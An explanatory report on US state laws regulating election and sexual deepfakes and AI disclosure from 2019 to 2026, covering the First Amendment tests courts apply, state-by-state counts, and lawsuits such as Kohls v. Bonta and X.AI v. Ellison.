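# State laws on deepfakes and AI disclosure in US courts, 2019 to 2026

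## What rules do courts use to judge a deepfake or AI law?

Deepfakes are images, video or audio, made or altered by computer and often with AI, that show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Since 2019 many US states have passed laws against sexual deepfakes and deepfakes in elections, and some have required the makers and users of AI systems to disclose facts about those systems. Speakers and technology companies have challenged several of these laws in court, mostly under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars Congress and the states from abridging the freedom of speech.

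Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a video of a candidate for governor admitting to taking bribes, and posts it a week before the election. The candidate never said this, and the state wants to fine the person who posted it under a law against deceptive election videos. Whether the state can do so depends heavily on how the legislature wrote the law: which videos it covers, what harm the state must prove, and who may sue.

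### Why falsehood alone is not enough

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected one argument a state might make for its law, that lies have no claim to protection. Xavier Alvarez, a new member of a southern California water district board, told his colleagues that he had received the Congressional Medal of Honor. He had never served in the military, and SCOTUSblog's *Opinion analysis* says he had no apparent reason to lie. Oxford University Press' *United States v. Alvarez* recounts that he had also claimed to have played professional hockey and to have been married to a film star. Only the claim about the medal was a crime, under the Stolen Valor Act of 2005, which punished anyone who falsely claimed a military decoration.

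Six justices voted to strike the act down and three to uphold it, but no line of reasoning won a majority, according to National Review. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, applied strict scrutiny, under which a law stands only if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Kagan, applied a milder test and reached the same result. Justice Alito and two others dissented.

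Kennedy's opinion rejected the idea that false speech as a whole is presumptively unprotected, as the law professor Tushnet (2012) noted. Kennedy feared that if Congress could punish this lie, legislatures could punish lies about an endless list of other subjects. The law firm Faegre Baker Daniels' *Supreme Court Decides United States v. Alvarez* explains that the government had not shown a direct causal link between lies about medals and the injury it wanted to prevent, and that it could have protected the medals' standing by publishing a database of recipients. Alito did not share Kennedy's fear, because he could think of no valuable speech that the act would suppress.

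Under *Alvarez*, therefore, government may not punish a statement merely because it is false. The decision does not settle how strictly courts must review laws against lies, because the four-justice plurality and the two concurring justices disagreed. It also left many older laws in place, and Kennedy distinguished those against perjury, lying to government officials and impersonating them. The decision allowed for a narrower statute, such as one that requires proof of specific harm, as Stars and Stripes' *Breaking down the Stolen Valor Act ruling* reported. Congress responded with the Stolen Valor Act of 2013, which covers only people who lie about their service to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit, according to Hudson's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Alvarez (2012)*.

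The First Amendment does not protect some kinds of speech. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated the traditional list, which includes defamation, fraud, obscenity and speech integral to a crime. Four exceptions matter for deepfakes.

- Defamation is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. A politician who sues must also prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, a rule that dates from 1964.
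- Fraud is a knowing lie about something material, on which another person relies to their loss.
- Obscenity has a three-part definition. The work as a whole must appeal to a prurient interest by community standards, show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Nudity by itself does not qualify, and it makes no difference to the definition whether the picture is fake or whether the person in it agreed.
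- Child sexual abuse material made with real children lost protection in 1982, even where it is not obscene, because making it abuses a child. In 2002 the Supreme Court declined to extend that rule to images generated without any real child. It left aside pictures of identifiable children altered to look sexual.

The candidate in the bribery video may well have a good defamation claim. A state's law becomes harder to defend in court when it covers more than defamation does, for example by punishing a clip before it has harmed anyone or by letting people sue who have suffered no harm.

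### From speech to scrutiny

A judge first asks whether the law regulates speech. A video that a person makes and posts is speech, whatever software he used. States sometimes try to avoid this question by calling what they regulate conduct, but the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (March 2026) shows that the label helps little. Colorado had forbidden licensed counselors to practice "conversion therapy" on minors and argued that the law governed treatment. The Court held, eight to one, that the law regulated speech as applied to Kaley Chiles, the counselor who sued, because she only talks with her clients. It compared her case with that of a man whom California had prosecuted for disturbing the peace because of the words on his jacket. A law against fake videos would likewise still regulate speech if the legislature called them "digital impersonation."

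The test is less predictable for laws that mainly regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally. The Congressional Research Service (2025), which advises Congress, notes that the Supreme Court has sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny to such laws and sometimes something close to the most lenient test. This uncertainty matters more for rules about software or business practices than for a ban on political videos.

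Next the judge asks whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of its subject or message. A ban on fake videos of candidates is content-based because an official has to know what a video shows to tell whether the ban covers it. A law that distinguishes true depictions from false ones is also content-based.

Viewpoint discrimination, which means treating speech differently because of the opinion it expresses, is worse. If the state's law covered only clips likely to hurt a candidate's chances, the bribery video would break it, but an equally fake video of the same candidate pulling a child out of a river would not. In *Chiles*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that governments must nearly always avoid viewpoint discrimination. It found such discrimination in Colorado's law, which let a counselor support a client's gender transition but not help a client who wanted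 to reverse one. The problem can remain even when an exception applies, since the Court has applied strict scrutiny to a law that punished only some "fighting words" according to their viewpoint. Justice Kagan, who agreed with the result in *Chiles*, thought a viewpoint-neutral law would raise a harder question, SCOTUSblog reported. The case has gone back to the lower courts, which must now apply the stricter test.

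A law can also discriminate by speaker, for instance by letting candidates post labeled fakes of themselves while forbidding other people to post them at all. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal judge in the Eastern District of California found that a California election law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker.

The answers decide how much the state must prove:

- Under strict scrutiny the state must show a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it. Content-based laws face this test unless an exception applies.
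- Under intermediate scrutiny the law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. Content-neutral laws usually face this test.
- Under rational-basis review almost any conceivable reason will do. Laws that reach only unprotected speech, such as obscenity, normally face no more than this.

*Paxton* shows how much the choice of test can affect the outcome. Texas required pornographic websites to check that their visitors were adults. The trial judge applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software. The federal appeals court applied rational-basis review and let the law stand. The U.S. Supreme Court chose intermediate scrutiny and upheld it, six to three. The majority explained that, under that test, Texas did not have to pick the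 least restrictive method or cover every website where a child might find such material. It also said that strict scrutiny works only if it is "almost always fatal in fact".

*Paxton* offers limited support to a state defending an election deepfake law. The majority treated the burden on adults as incidental because Texas was using its existing power to keep children from material that is obscene for them. The list of exceptions includes no comparable power to keep voters from false political videos. The state would therefore probably face strict scrutiny if it enforced its law against the maker of the bribery clip. It could cite the integrity of elections as a compelling interest, but it would have more trouble explaining why a defamation suit, a public correction or a narrower statute would not have been enough.

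### Labels and compelled speech

Instead of banning a deepfake, a state could let people post it with a notice that AI made it. But the First Amendment also protects the choice not to speak. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that California had regulated speech by content when it required crisis pregnancy clinics to give their clients certain messages. An AI label is also a message, and it changes the work that carries it, as when a joke has to begin by saying that it is a joke.

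Courts review required commercial disclosures more leniently under the Zauderer test. The test comes from a 1985 case in which the Supreme Court let Ohio discipline a lawyer named Zauderer, whose advertisement promised clients that they would owe no legal fees if they lost but didn't mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court reasoned that an advertiser has little interest in withholding accurate facts about his own terms. A state may therefore require him to disclose factual, uncontroversial information about those terms if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. *Chiles* restated the rule in 2026 for "commercial speech" and did not suggest that it extends to political argument.

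A company that sells a chatbot can expect a fairly lenient test if a state requires it to tell customers that they are talking to software. The state could not count on the same leniency if it required a label on a political video posted by someone who is not selling anything. Disclosures that require a judgment, such as a company's own assessment of whether its system discriminates, fall between these cases because the parties can argue over whether the information is factual or uncontroversial.

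Courts also disagree about when a disclosure requirement is too burdensome. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social media platforms could remove and rank posts, and required them to explain removals to users. One federal appeals court thought explaining millions of decisions a day was unduly burdensome, while another thought the platforms could expand a complaints process they already ran. The Supreme Court left the disagreement to the lower courts, instructing them to ask, for each service the laws covered, whether the explanations unduly burdened expression.

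### Vague laws, overbroad laws and facial challenges

A law can also be challenged as too vague under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process. A law is too vague if an ordinary person cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. A ban on videos "likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects" is open to this challenge because nobody can say in advance which videos it covers.

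A clear law can still be overbroad, meaning that it forbids too much protected speech. For example, a law that said "No one may post an altered image of a candidate" would be easy to understand, but it would also ban caricatures.

The role of overbreadth depends on whether the plaintiff brings an as-applied or a facial challenge. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff argues only that the law cannot constitutionally be applied to their own speech. In *Chiles*, for example, the counselor accepted that Colorado could ban physical techniques and sought protection only for talk therapy. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff argues that the law is invalid in general. Outside free-speech cases, that plaintiff must normally show that the law has no valid application, or at least no plainly legitimate scope. The Supreme Court has set a lower standard for free-speech cases, in which a court can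 strike down the whole law if its unconstitutional applications are substantial relative to its legitimate ones.

In *Moody*, the U.S. Supreme Court required judges to make that comparison. They must first work out what the law covers and whom it binds, then decide which applications violate the First Amendment and weigh those against the rest. The two appeals courts had looked almost entirely at Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Nobody had established what the laws meant for direct messages, Gmail's filters, customer reviews on the marketplace Etsy or the payment service Venmo. The Court set aside both judgments, including the one that had favored the platforms. But it said Texas was unlikely to succeed in enforcing its limits on the platforms' main feeds.

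In April 2025, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi set aside an injunction against the state's law on minors' use of online platforms because the trial judge had not done the factual analysis that *Moody* requires (Higginbotham, 2025). The appeals court did not rule that the law was valid.

For an election deepfake law, a court might compare the fakes that the state can probably punish with satire, exaggeration and fakes that harm no one. The punishable fakes could include a cloned voice that gives voters the wrong polling date to keep them at home, or a video that meets every element of defamation. The law's wording determines how many fakes it covers in each group. A challenger can also argue that every application shares the same defect, such as a viewpoint-based definition, which would leave the court little to compare. States will answer that a judge should wait for an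 actual case against a speaker.

### Outcomes that decide less than they seem to

Many of these lawsuits end or pause for reasons that have little to do with whether the law violates the First Amendment. The first is standing. A federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff shows a real or imminent injury that the law causes and a ruling could remedy. Speakers can sue before being prosecuted if they intend to say something the law appears to forbid and face a credible threat of enforcement. Chiles met that requirement because she had spoken in the forbidden way before, wanted to continue, and Colorado would not rule out enforcing the law against her. A satirist who clearly labels his videos as parody may have more difficulty challenging a law that covers only videos a reasonable viewer would think are real. If he loses for lack of standing, the judge has decided only that he is the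 wrong plaintiff, and someone else can still challenge the law.

Because lawsuits take years, challengers usually ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks enforcement while the case goes on. They must show that they are likely to win, that they will otherwise suffer irreparable harm, and that fairness to both sides and the public interest favor the order. A challenger who waits a year after a law takes effect before asking for an injunction undercuts the claim of urgent harm, and a judge can refuse for that reason without deciding who is likely to win. If a judge does grant the injunction, the final judgment may still differ, because the order rests on a prediction of who will win.

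Courts also consider preemption, which means asking whether a state law conflicts with federal law and is therefore displaced by it. For online services, the federal law at issue is usually Section 230, a 1996 statute. A New York court had held that an online service could be liable as the publisher of its users' defamatory posts because it advertised itself as screening out bad content. Congress responded with two protections, as a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Paxton* opinion recounts. No one may treat a service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, and a service is not liable for removing objectionable material in good faith. The statute also bars liability under any inconsistent state law. Its exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property law.

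If the state fined the website that hosted the bribery video, the website would invoke Section 230, which protects it from liability for other people's content. The stranger could not invoke it, because he made the clip. It is less clear whether the company behind the AI tool could. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating content as a provider of it, and it is unclear from the 1996 text whether a company is partly responsible for an image its software generates on request. If a judge holds that Section 230 preempts a state law, the state may still pursue the makers of deepfakes. Because such a ruling concerns a conflict between two statutes, Congress could also change the result by amending Section 230, which it could not do if the state law violated the First Amendment.

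A challenger can also win an order that leaves most other people unprotected. Before *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025) reached the U.S. Supreme Court, three federal judges had blocked a presidential order on citizenship for everyone in the country. The Court held that such universal injunctions likely exceed the power that Congress gave federal courts in 1789, and it limited the injunctions to what the plaintiffs needed for complete relief. It did not decide whether the citizenship order was lawful. The Court's reasoning also applies to injunctions against state laws. It relied partly on an earlier case in which state officials had confiscated a man's alcohol under an unconstitutional law. He won an injunction, but the Court refused to extend it to other people in his position.

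SCOTUSblog pointed out that relief for a plaintiff sometimes helps others too, as when a judge orders a new voting map. An order not to prosecute one satirist is easier to confine to him. Plaintiffs who want wider protection can bring a class action if they can show that the group is large, that its members share common questions, and that the people suing represent them fairly. *CASA* left open whether an association can win protection for members its complaint does not identify, which matters to the trade groups behind many technology cases. Apart from any injunction, a federal appeals court's ruling sets a precedent that binds the trial judges in its region, while a trial judge's ruling binds no other judge.

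| Outcome | What it establishes | What it does not establish |
|---|---|---|
| No standing | This plaintiff cannot bring this case | That the law is valid |
| Preliminary injunction refused for delay | The plaintiff did not show an urgent need | Who would win on free speech |
| Preliminary injunction granted on First Amendment grounds | The challenger will probably win | A final ruling that the law is invalid |
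| Injunction set aside under *Moody* | The judge must compare the law's valid and invalid applications | That the law is constitutional |
| Section 230 preempts the law | The state cannot enforce it against the services that Section 230 shields | That the law violates free speech, or that makers of deepfakes are safe from it |
| As-applied win | The law cannot reach this plaintiff's speech | That it is invalid for everyone |
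| Facial win in a final judgment | The law is invalid in general, subject to appeal | An injunction that protects people outside the case |

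## What have the states passed since 2019, and which laws have been challenged?

By the end of July 2026, 49 of the 50 states had passed at least one law on deepfakes, and 87 percent of those laws dated from 2024 or later. Both figures come from *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (Ryan, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics. Most of the deepfake laws concern sexual images or elections. Other laws, many of which do not mention deepfakes, require the makers and users of AI systems to disclose facts about those systems.

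Both parties have passed deepfake laws. Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) counted 174 passed between 2019 and July 10, 2025. Of these, 80 came from states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers, 69 from states where Democrats did, and 25 from states with divided government. States passed 58 more in roughly the first seven months of 2026.

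### Counting the election laws

Published counts of states with election deepfake laws range from 29 to 33, mainly because the organizations counting them differ on whether to include laws that are no longer in effect. Ballotpedia counts every state that has ever passed one. Its 33 include Massachusetts, whose law expired after ten weeks, and Hawaii, whose law a court struck down.

The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), which does research for state legislatures, counts the laws in effect. Its total in August was 29 states, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026). NCSL listed California and Hawaii separately because courts had permanently blocked their laws. Adding those two and Massachusetts gives 32, and the remaining difference of one state is probably due to which statutes each organization regards as election laws.

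The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen lists individual bills, including those that failed. On June 15, 2026, its *Tracker* showed an enacted law in 33 states. The group uses a lower number in its announcements. Its *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* counts Maryland as the 30th state with such a law, in 2026. This lower number fits the group's list only if Massachusetts and Hawaii are excluded.

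The better count of states that have tried to regulate election deepfakes is 33, and the better count of those with a law in effect before the 2026 midterms is 29. The 29 is still incomplete, because California's permanent injunctions cover only two of the state's September 2024 laws, AB 2839 and AB 2655, and not a third, AB 2355. WashU Law's *Political Media* cites AB 2355 as an example of the usual approach, which requires political committees to disclose when AI generated or substantially altered an ad.

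Public Citizen's dates show how suddenly the subject took off.

| Year | States that passed their first election deepfake law | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | California, Texas | 2 |
| 2023 | Michigan, Minnesota, Washington | 5 |
| 2024 | Alabama, Arizona, Colorado, Delaware, Florida, Hawaii, Idaho, Indiana, Massachusetts, Mississippi, New Hampshire, New Mexico, New York, Oregon, Utah, Wisconsin | 21 |
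| 2025 | Kentucky, Montana, Nevada, North Dakota, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, South Dakota | 28 |
| 2026, to June 15 | Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee, Vermont | 33 |

Some states have needed more than one attempt. Louisiana's governor vetoed two bills in June 2024, and a new bill became law two years later. Virginia's governor vetoed two bills in March 2025, and Public Citizen still listed no election deepfake law for the state in June 2026. The Massachusetts House passed two bills in February 2026 to replace the state's expired law.

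### Texas and California in 2019

One of the two earliest election laws, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 751*, made it a crime to create a deepfake video and cause its publication within 30 days of an election, "with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election". The National Law Review reprints the law's definition, which covers a video "created with the intent to deceive" that appears to show a real person doing something that did not happen. A staff table from the Montana Legislature gives the maximum penalty as a year in prison and a $4,000 fine.

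The Texas law covers only video, so it does not apply to a cloned voice in a phone call. It also seems not to cover someone who shares a fake that another person made, because the offender must both create the video and cause its publication. The law is broader in other ways. The person in the video need not be a candidate, the state need not prove that anyone believed the video, and a label is no defense.

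California's AB 730, whose text FindLaw reproduces, restricted deceptive images, audio and video of a candidate on the ballot for 60 days before an election. The state had banned campaign material with superimposed photographs of candidates in 1998, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Two New California Laws Tackle Deepfake Videos in Politics and Porn* (2019) describes AB 730 as an attempt to update that law for AI. AB 730 covered only people who acted with "actual malice", the same knowledge or recklessness that politicians must prove in defamation suits, and who intended "to injure the candidate's reputation or to deceive a voter". Videos were exempt if they carried the words "This video has been manipulated", as were images and recordings with an equivalent label. Candidates, not prosecutors, enforced the law by asking a court to stop publication or award damages.

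In Texas, someone who makes a deepfake of a candidate confessing to bribery and posts it a week before the vote commits a crime if he meant to deceive people and hurt the candidate, even if he labels it. California's AB 730 would have allowed the same post with the required label.

### Later election laws

Most legislatures followed California's 2019 model and required labels on election deepfakes. R Street Institute's *Update on 2025 State Legislation to Regulate Election Deepfakes* (2025) found that 17 of the first 20 states required a label and three chose a ban: Texas, Minnesota and California, which had moved to a ban with AB 2839. Maryland passed a ban in 2026. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also lists Oregon as a ban state, but *Deepfakes in Elections* (Kuckuk, 2025), an NCSL analyst's presentation to Utah legislators, lists it as a label state,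 as does NCSL's 2026 count.

States differ in what they require of a label beyond a short statement. Some prescribe the exact words and the font size. Colorado and Utah also require information in the metadata, the descriptive data stored inside a file. In Colorado, the metadata must include the disclosure, identify the tool that made the deepfake, and give the date and time of its creation.

In July 2025, 18 of the 28 states with laws on election deepfakes applied them only within a certain number of days of an election. MultiState gives 90 days as the usual period. Texas has kept its 30-day period, Montana uses 60 days for certain elections, and Colorado starts 60 days before a primary and 90 days before a general election. California's AB 2839 began 120 days before an election and in some cases continued for 60 days after it. Maryland's ban applies all year. A longer period covers more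 of the fakes that circulate early, but it restricts more political speech, which makes the law harder to defend under strict scrutiny.

States also differ in the state of mind they require. Some must prove that the person intended to deceive. Others punish anyone who distributed a fake and "should have known" it was one, a negligence standard that is easier to meet than actual malice. In those states, a campaign volunteer who forwards a convincing clip without checking it could be liable.

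Many state deepfake laws protect satire by covering only media realistic enough to convince a reasonable person that the events took place, which excludes obvious jokes. Many also explicitly exempt satire and parody, along with news organizations and online platforms. To qualify for the news exemption in many states, a broadcaster that shows a suspected deepfake must tell viewers that its authenticity is in doubt, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026).

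Tech Policy Press' *Regulating Election Deepfakes* found that all the state laws it compared, except those of Texas, Minnesota and New York, named a tool or method for making deepfakes, usually AI. New Mexico defined AI, while Wisconsin used the term without defining it.

Penalties range from small fines to prison. Colorado bases its fine on the amount spent to promote the deepfake. In some states a second offense, or a fake meant to incite violence, brings a longer prison term. Most states let the depicted candidate sue whoever paid for the ad. California allowed anyone to sue, so a creator's political opponents could take him to court without having been harmed. Maryland allows only the state to enforce its law.

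Nearly all of these duties fall on the people who make, pay for or distribute the media. California's AB 2655 was unusual because it required large platforms to block some election deepfakes and label others. A few states have instead given people a property-like right in their own face and voice. According to Wiley, a candidate in Montana or Virginia could sue over an AI imitation much as a company sues over a trademark. In July 2026, after losing in court, Hawaii passed a law that does not single out elections and instead covers deepfakes in any ad made without the consent of the person shown.

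### Sexual deepfakes

Virginia and California passed the first state laws on sexual deepfakes in 2019. It was already a crime in Virginia to maliciously share nude or sexual images to coerce, harass or intimidate someone, and the state extended that crime to falsely created images. California's AB 602 let the person depicted sue whoever made and shared the material without consent, but exempted works of political or newsworthy value.

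AB 602 also provided that a disclaimer was no defense, whereas AB 730, which California's governor signed at the same time, allowed that defense. The bills differ because a fake campaign video does little harm to voters who know it is fake, but a fake nude humiliates the person in it even if every viewer knows. For the same reason, laws on fake nudes depend on consent and do not need a time limit.

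Other states were slow to follow, but then most acted within a short period. Ballotpedia counted 32 states with deepfake laws in January 2025, 45 that July and 48 in July 2026. Of the 64 deepfake laws that states adopted in roughly the first half of 2025, 42 dealt with sexual material and eight with politics.

Of the 48 states, 36 have legislated on both child sexual abuse material and intimate images of adults. The rest have legislated on only one of the two, so the total includes states that have only updated their laws on child abuse images. MultiState's *State Laws on Nonconsensual Explicit Deepfakes* (2026) uses a narrower measure and finds that "over half" of the states have made nonconsensual explicit deepfakes a crime. Ballotpedia leaves out laws from before 2019, although some states have had rules on computer-generated images of children since the 1990s.

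The early laws punished individuals who made or shared a picture. Minnesota's HF 1606, in effect since August 1, 2026, instead bans nudification tools, software that turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexual image. The penalty is $500,000 per violation, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page on AI Challenge Watch, where Pamela Chestek tracks lawsuits against state AI laws. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, describes the law as one of strict liability, meaning that a company can be liable even if it didn't know or intend that its product would make such an image. Platforms' duties come mainly from the federal Take It Down Act, which requires them to remove nonconsensual sexual deepfakes.

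### Disclosure by makers and users of AI

Neither Ballotpedia's list nor Public Citizen's gives a comparable total for disclosure laws, because Public Citizen tracks only election bills and Ballotpedia includes a disclosure law only if it concerns deepfakes. The disclosure laws require four main kinds of disclosure.

- Notices that a bot is a bot. A California law in force since July 2019 forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Newer laws in California and New York cover companion chatbots, which hold personal conversations with users over time, and require reminders that the user is not talking to a human.
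- Summaries of training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level description of the datasets behind their systems.
- Provenance labels, which record where a piece of media came from. California's AI Transparency Act, part of which took effect in August 2026, makes large providers of generative AI put hidden marks in the images, video and audio that their systems produce.
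- Notices of synthetic performers. A New York law signed in December 2025 requires advertisers to disclose that a person in an ad is an AI creation if they know it. Fines start at $1,000.

These disclosure duties fall mostly on businesses that sell or advertise something, where courts are most likely to apply the lenient Zauderer test. The laws differ in how much a company must reveal and to whom. AB 2013 makes developers publish their summaries, while California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, lets them remove trade secrets from public documents. The Institute for Law & AI says that option may protect a law from the claim that the state has taken a company's property.

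Colorado's AI Act of 2024 aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. It required disclosure notices and also imposed duties to manage the risk of discrimination.

### Which laws have gone to court

Reports of these lawsuits often make the rulings sound broader than they are. In *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, Lutey (2026) described a victory for a former legislator and a political committee. The injunction protects only those two plaintiffs, and everyone else in Montana must still obey the law, because the judge applied the limit on universal injunctions from *CASA* (AI Challenge Watch, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*).

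AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* wrongly calls a March 2026 order on AB 2013 the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law. The judge only denied a preliminary injunction to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes the order as finding a "distinct possibility", but not a likelihood, that xAI would win on free speech. The case is on appeal, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* said a decision was expected before the end of 2026.

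The federal government joined the challenge to Colorado's law. In 2025 Congress had considered barring states from regulating AI models for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws (Alston & Bird, 2026). xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department intervened on xAI's side two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated equal protection by exempting AI tools that promote diversity or make up for past discrimination (LexisNexis, 2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) counted the case as the task force's first win.

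The table lists the known challenges and the latest stage of each. Ballotpedia's dates for the California election cases come from its *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*.

| Law | Court and case | Outcome and date | Ground | Latest known stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839, election ban | Eastern District of California, *Kohls v. Bonta* | Permanent injunction, August 29, 2025 | First Amendment | State appealed September 19, 2025 | Ballotpedia |
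| California AB 2655, platform duty | Same court and litigation | Permanent injunction for X Corp. and Rumble, August 20, 2025 | Section 230; no ruling on free speech | Final judgment in the trial court | Ballotpedia |
| Hawaii SB 2687, election deepfakes | Federal trial court in Hawaii | Permanent injunction, by June 2026 | First Amendment | Not in effect, August 2026 | Axios |
| Minnesota election ban | District of Minnesota, *Kohls v. Ellison* | Preliminary injunction refused, January 2025 | Standing and delay | In effect, August 2026; X Corp. sued separately in 2025 | Axios |
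| Montana SB 25, election label | District of Montana, *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* | Preliminary injunction for the plaintiffs only, September 16, 2026 | First Amendment | Case continues in the trial court | AI Challenge Watch |
| Minnesota HF 1606, nudification tools | District of Minnesota, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* | Preliminary injunction refused, September 4, 2026 | Delay and no irreparable harm; no ruling on free speech | Before the Eighth Circuit, November 2026 | Kosseff |
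| California AB 2013, training data | Central District of California, *X.AI LLC v. Bonta* | Preliminary injunction refused, March 4, 2026 | xAI not shown likely to win | On appeal; outside briefs due July 22, 2026 | CAIDP |
| Colorado AI Act | Federal trial court in Colorado | Win for the Justice Department, reported June 2026 | Department's claim: equal protection | Suit and intervention, April 2026 | Washington Legal Foundation |

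At least four of the 33 states that have passed an election deepfake law have had to defend it in court. At least one of the 48 states with sexual deepfake laws, Minnesota, has also been sued, but over its ban on a tool rather than a law against making or sharing the images. At least two states have faced suits over AI disclosure or broader AI rules, though no total for those laws is available for comparison.

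These minimums probably miss some challenges to criminal laws. Lawsuits by companies or satirists against a state attorney general attract press coverage, but a defendant can raise the First Amendment in an ordinary prosecution that few people outside the courtroom notice. *Ex parte Stafford* (2023) shows how this can happen. A Texas appeals court held unconstitutional subsection (b) of the election code section that also contains the state's deepfake ban, and the case then went to the state's highest criminal court. The deepfake ban, subsection (d), was not at issue.

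## Why did California's two election deepfake laws fall?

California enacted three laws on election deepfakes in September 2024, and within a year John A. Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, had ruled against two of them. He held that AB 2839, a ban on many election deepfakes, violates the First Amendment. He also held that Section 230 preempts AB 2655, which required large online platforms to remove or label such material. He has not decided whether AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment. The state has appealed the Section 230 ruling but not the First Amendment ruling.

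### The Harris video

Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name "Mr Reagan". On July 26, 2024, he posted a fake campaign ad for Vice President Kamala Harris with the word "parody" in the title. An AI imitation of her voice narrated the ad and called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared the video on X the same day, and his post drew more than 100 million views, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). Two days later, Governor Gavin Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in an ad like this one "should be illegal". On September 17, he signed AB 2839 and AB 2655.

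The plaintiffs are only partly right to present the laws as the governor's answer to a joke. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026) argues that the legislature sped up AB 2655 after Newsom's post, but it also cites a version of the bill from February 2024, five months before the video. Newsom himself connected the legislation to the video. X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) quotes him as writing, after the signing, that he had "just signed a bill to make this illegal".

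Kohls sued on the day of the signing. The satire website The Babylon Bee followed, along with Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who wanted to repost the Harris video. X Corp. and the video platform Rumble brought their own suits against AB 2655. By the end of December, Mendez had joined all these cases to Kohls's, according to the docket of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California.

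### What AB 2839 banned

AB 2839 applied to any person, committee or other entity that knowingly and "with malice" distributed an ad or other election communication containing "materially deceptive" content. Its main clauses were these:

- Materially deceptive content meant audio or visual media that someone had digitally created or altered so that it "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record".
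- A fake of a candidate broke the law if it was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or "electoral prospects". A fake of an election official, an elected official, a ballot, a voting machine or a polling place broke it if it was reasonably likely to "falsely undermine confidence" in an election's outcome.
- The ban started 120 days before any election in California. For fakes of officials and voting equipment it ran until 60 days afterward, but for fakes of candidates it did not continue past the election.
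- Anyone who received the content could sue for damages, attorney's fees and an order to stop its distribution. A person who had merely reposted it could be the defendant.
- Satire and parody escaped the ban only with a label stating that the media "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody". In a video, the label had to stay on screen from beginning to end, in type at least as large as the largest other text.
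- Candidates could post fakes of themselves under a similar rule. If the fake was a sound recording, it needed a spoken notice at the start, at the end and every two minutes in between.

Kohls's title did not satisfy the labeling rule, and the required text at the required size would have covered the whole picture.

### What AB 2655 required of platforms

AB 2655 covered websites, apps and search engines with at least a million California users in the previous year. Suppose that three weeks before the election, a state senate candidate found a fake video on X in which she appeared to admit taking bribes. The law required X to give her an easy way to report it and to tell her within 36 hours what it had done. If the video was materially deceptive and likely to hurt her, and X knew this or recklessly disregarded it, X had to remove the video within 72 hours of her report. It also had to remove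 identical or very similar copies when it discovered them or someone pointed them out.

If X refused, the candidate could ask a court to order the removal, and the court had to give her case priority. The state attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys could also sue. None of them could claim damages under AB 2655, and an ordinary viewer could not sue.

The removal duty applied from 120 days before an election through election day, and for another 60 days if the fake concerned election officials. A labeling duty began six months before the election and covered fakes posted outside the removal period and some fakes in ads. The label had to say that the content "has been manipulated and is not authentic" and lead to a further explanation, whose contents the law did not specify. Unlike AB 2839, the law exempted satire and parody without requiring a label, although it defined neither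 term.

The platforms' main practical complaint was that AB 2655 gave them an incentive to remove lawful videos. A company could be sued for leaving up a video the law covered, but faced no penalty under AB 2655 for removing a lawful one. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, which represents Rumble, users upload about 12,000 hours of video to the platform every day, and the company relies on human reviewers. A reviewer who had 36 hours to decide whether an obscure local official had really said something would be tempted to delete the video.

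### October 2024: an injunction against most of AB 2839

Judge Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, fifteen days after it took effect. The state did not dispute that Kohls had standing. It argued that the law punished only knowing falsehoods that caused tangible harm, which *Alvarez* had left legislatures some power to punish.

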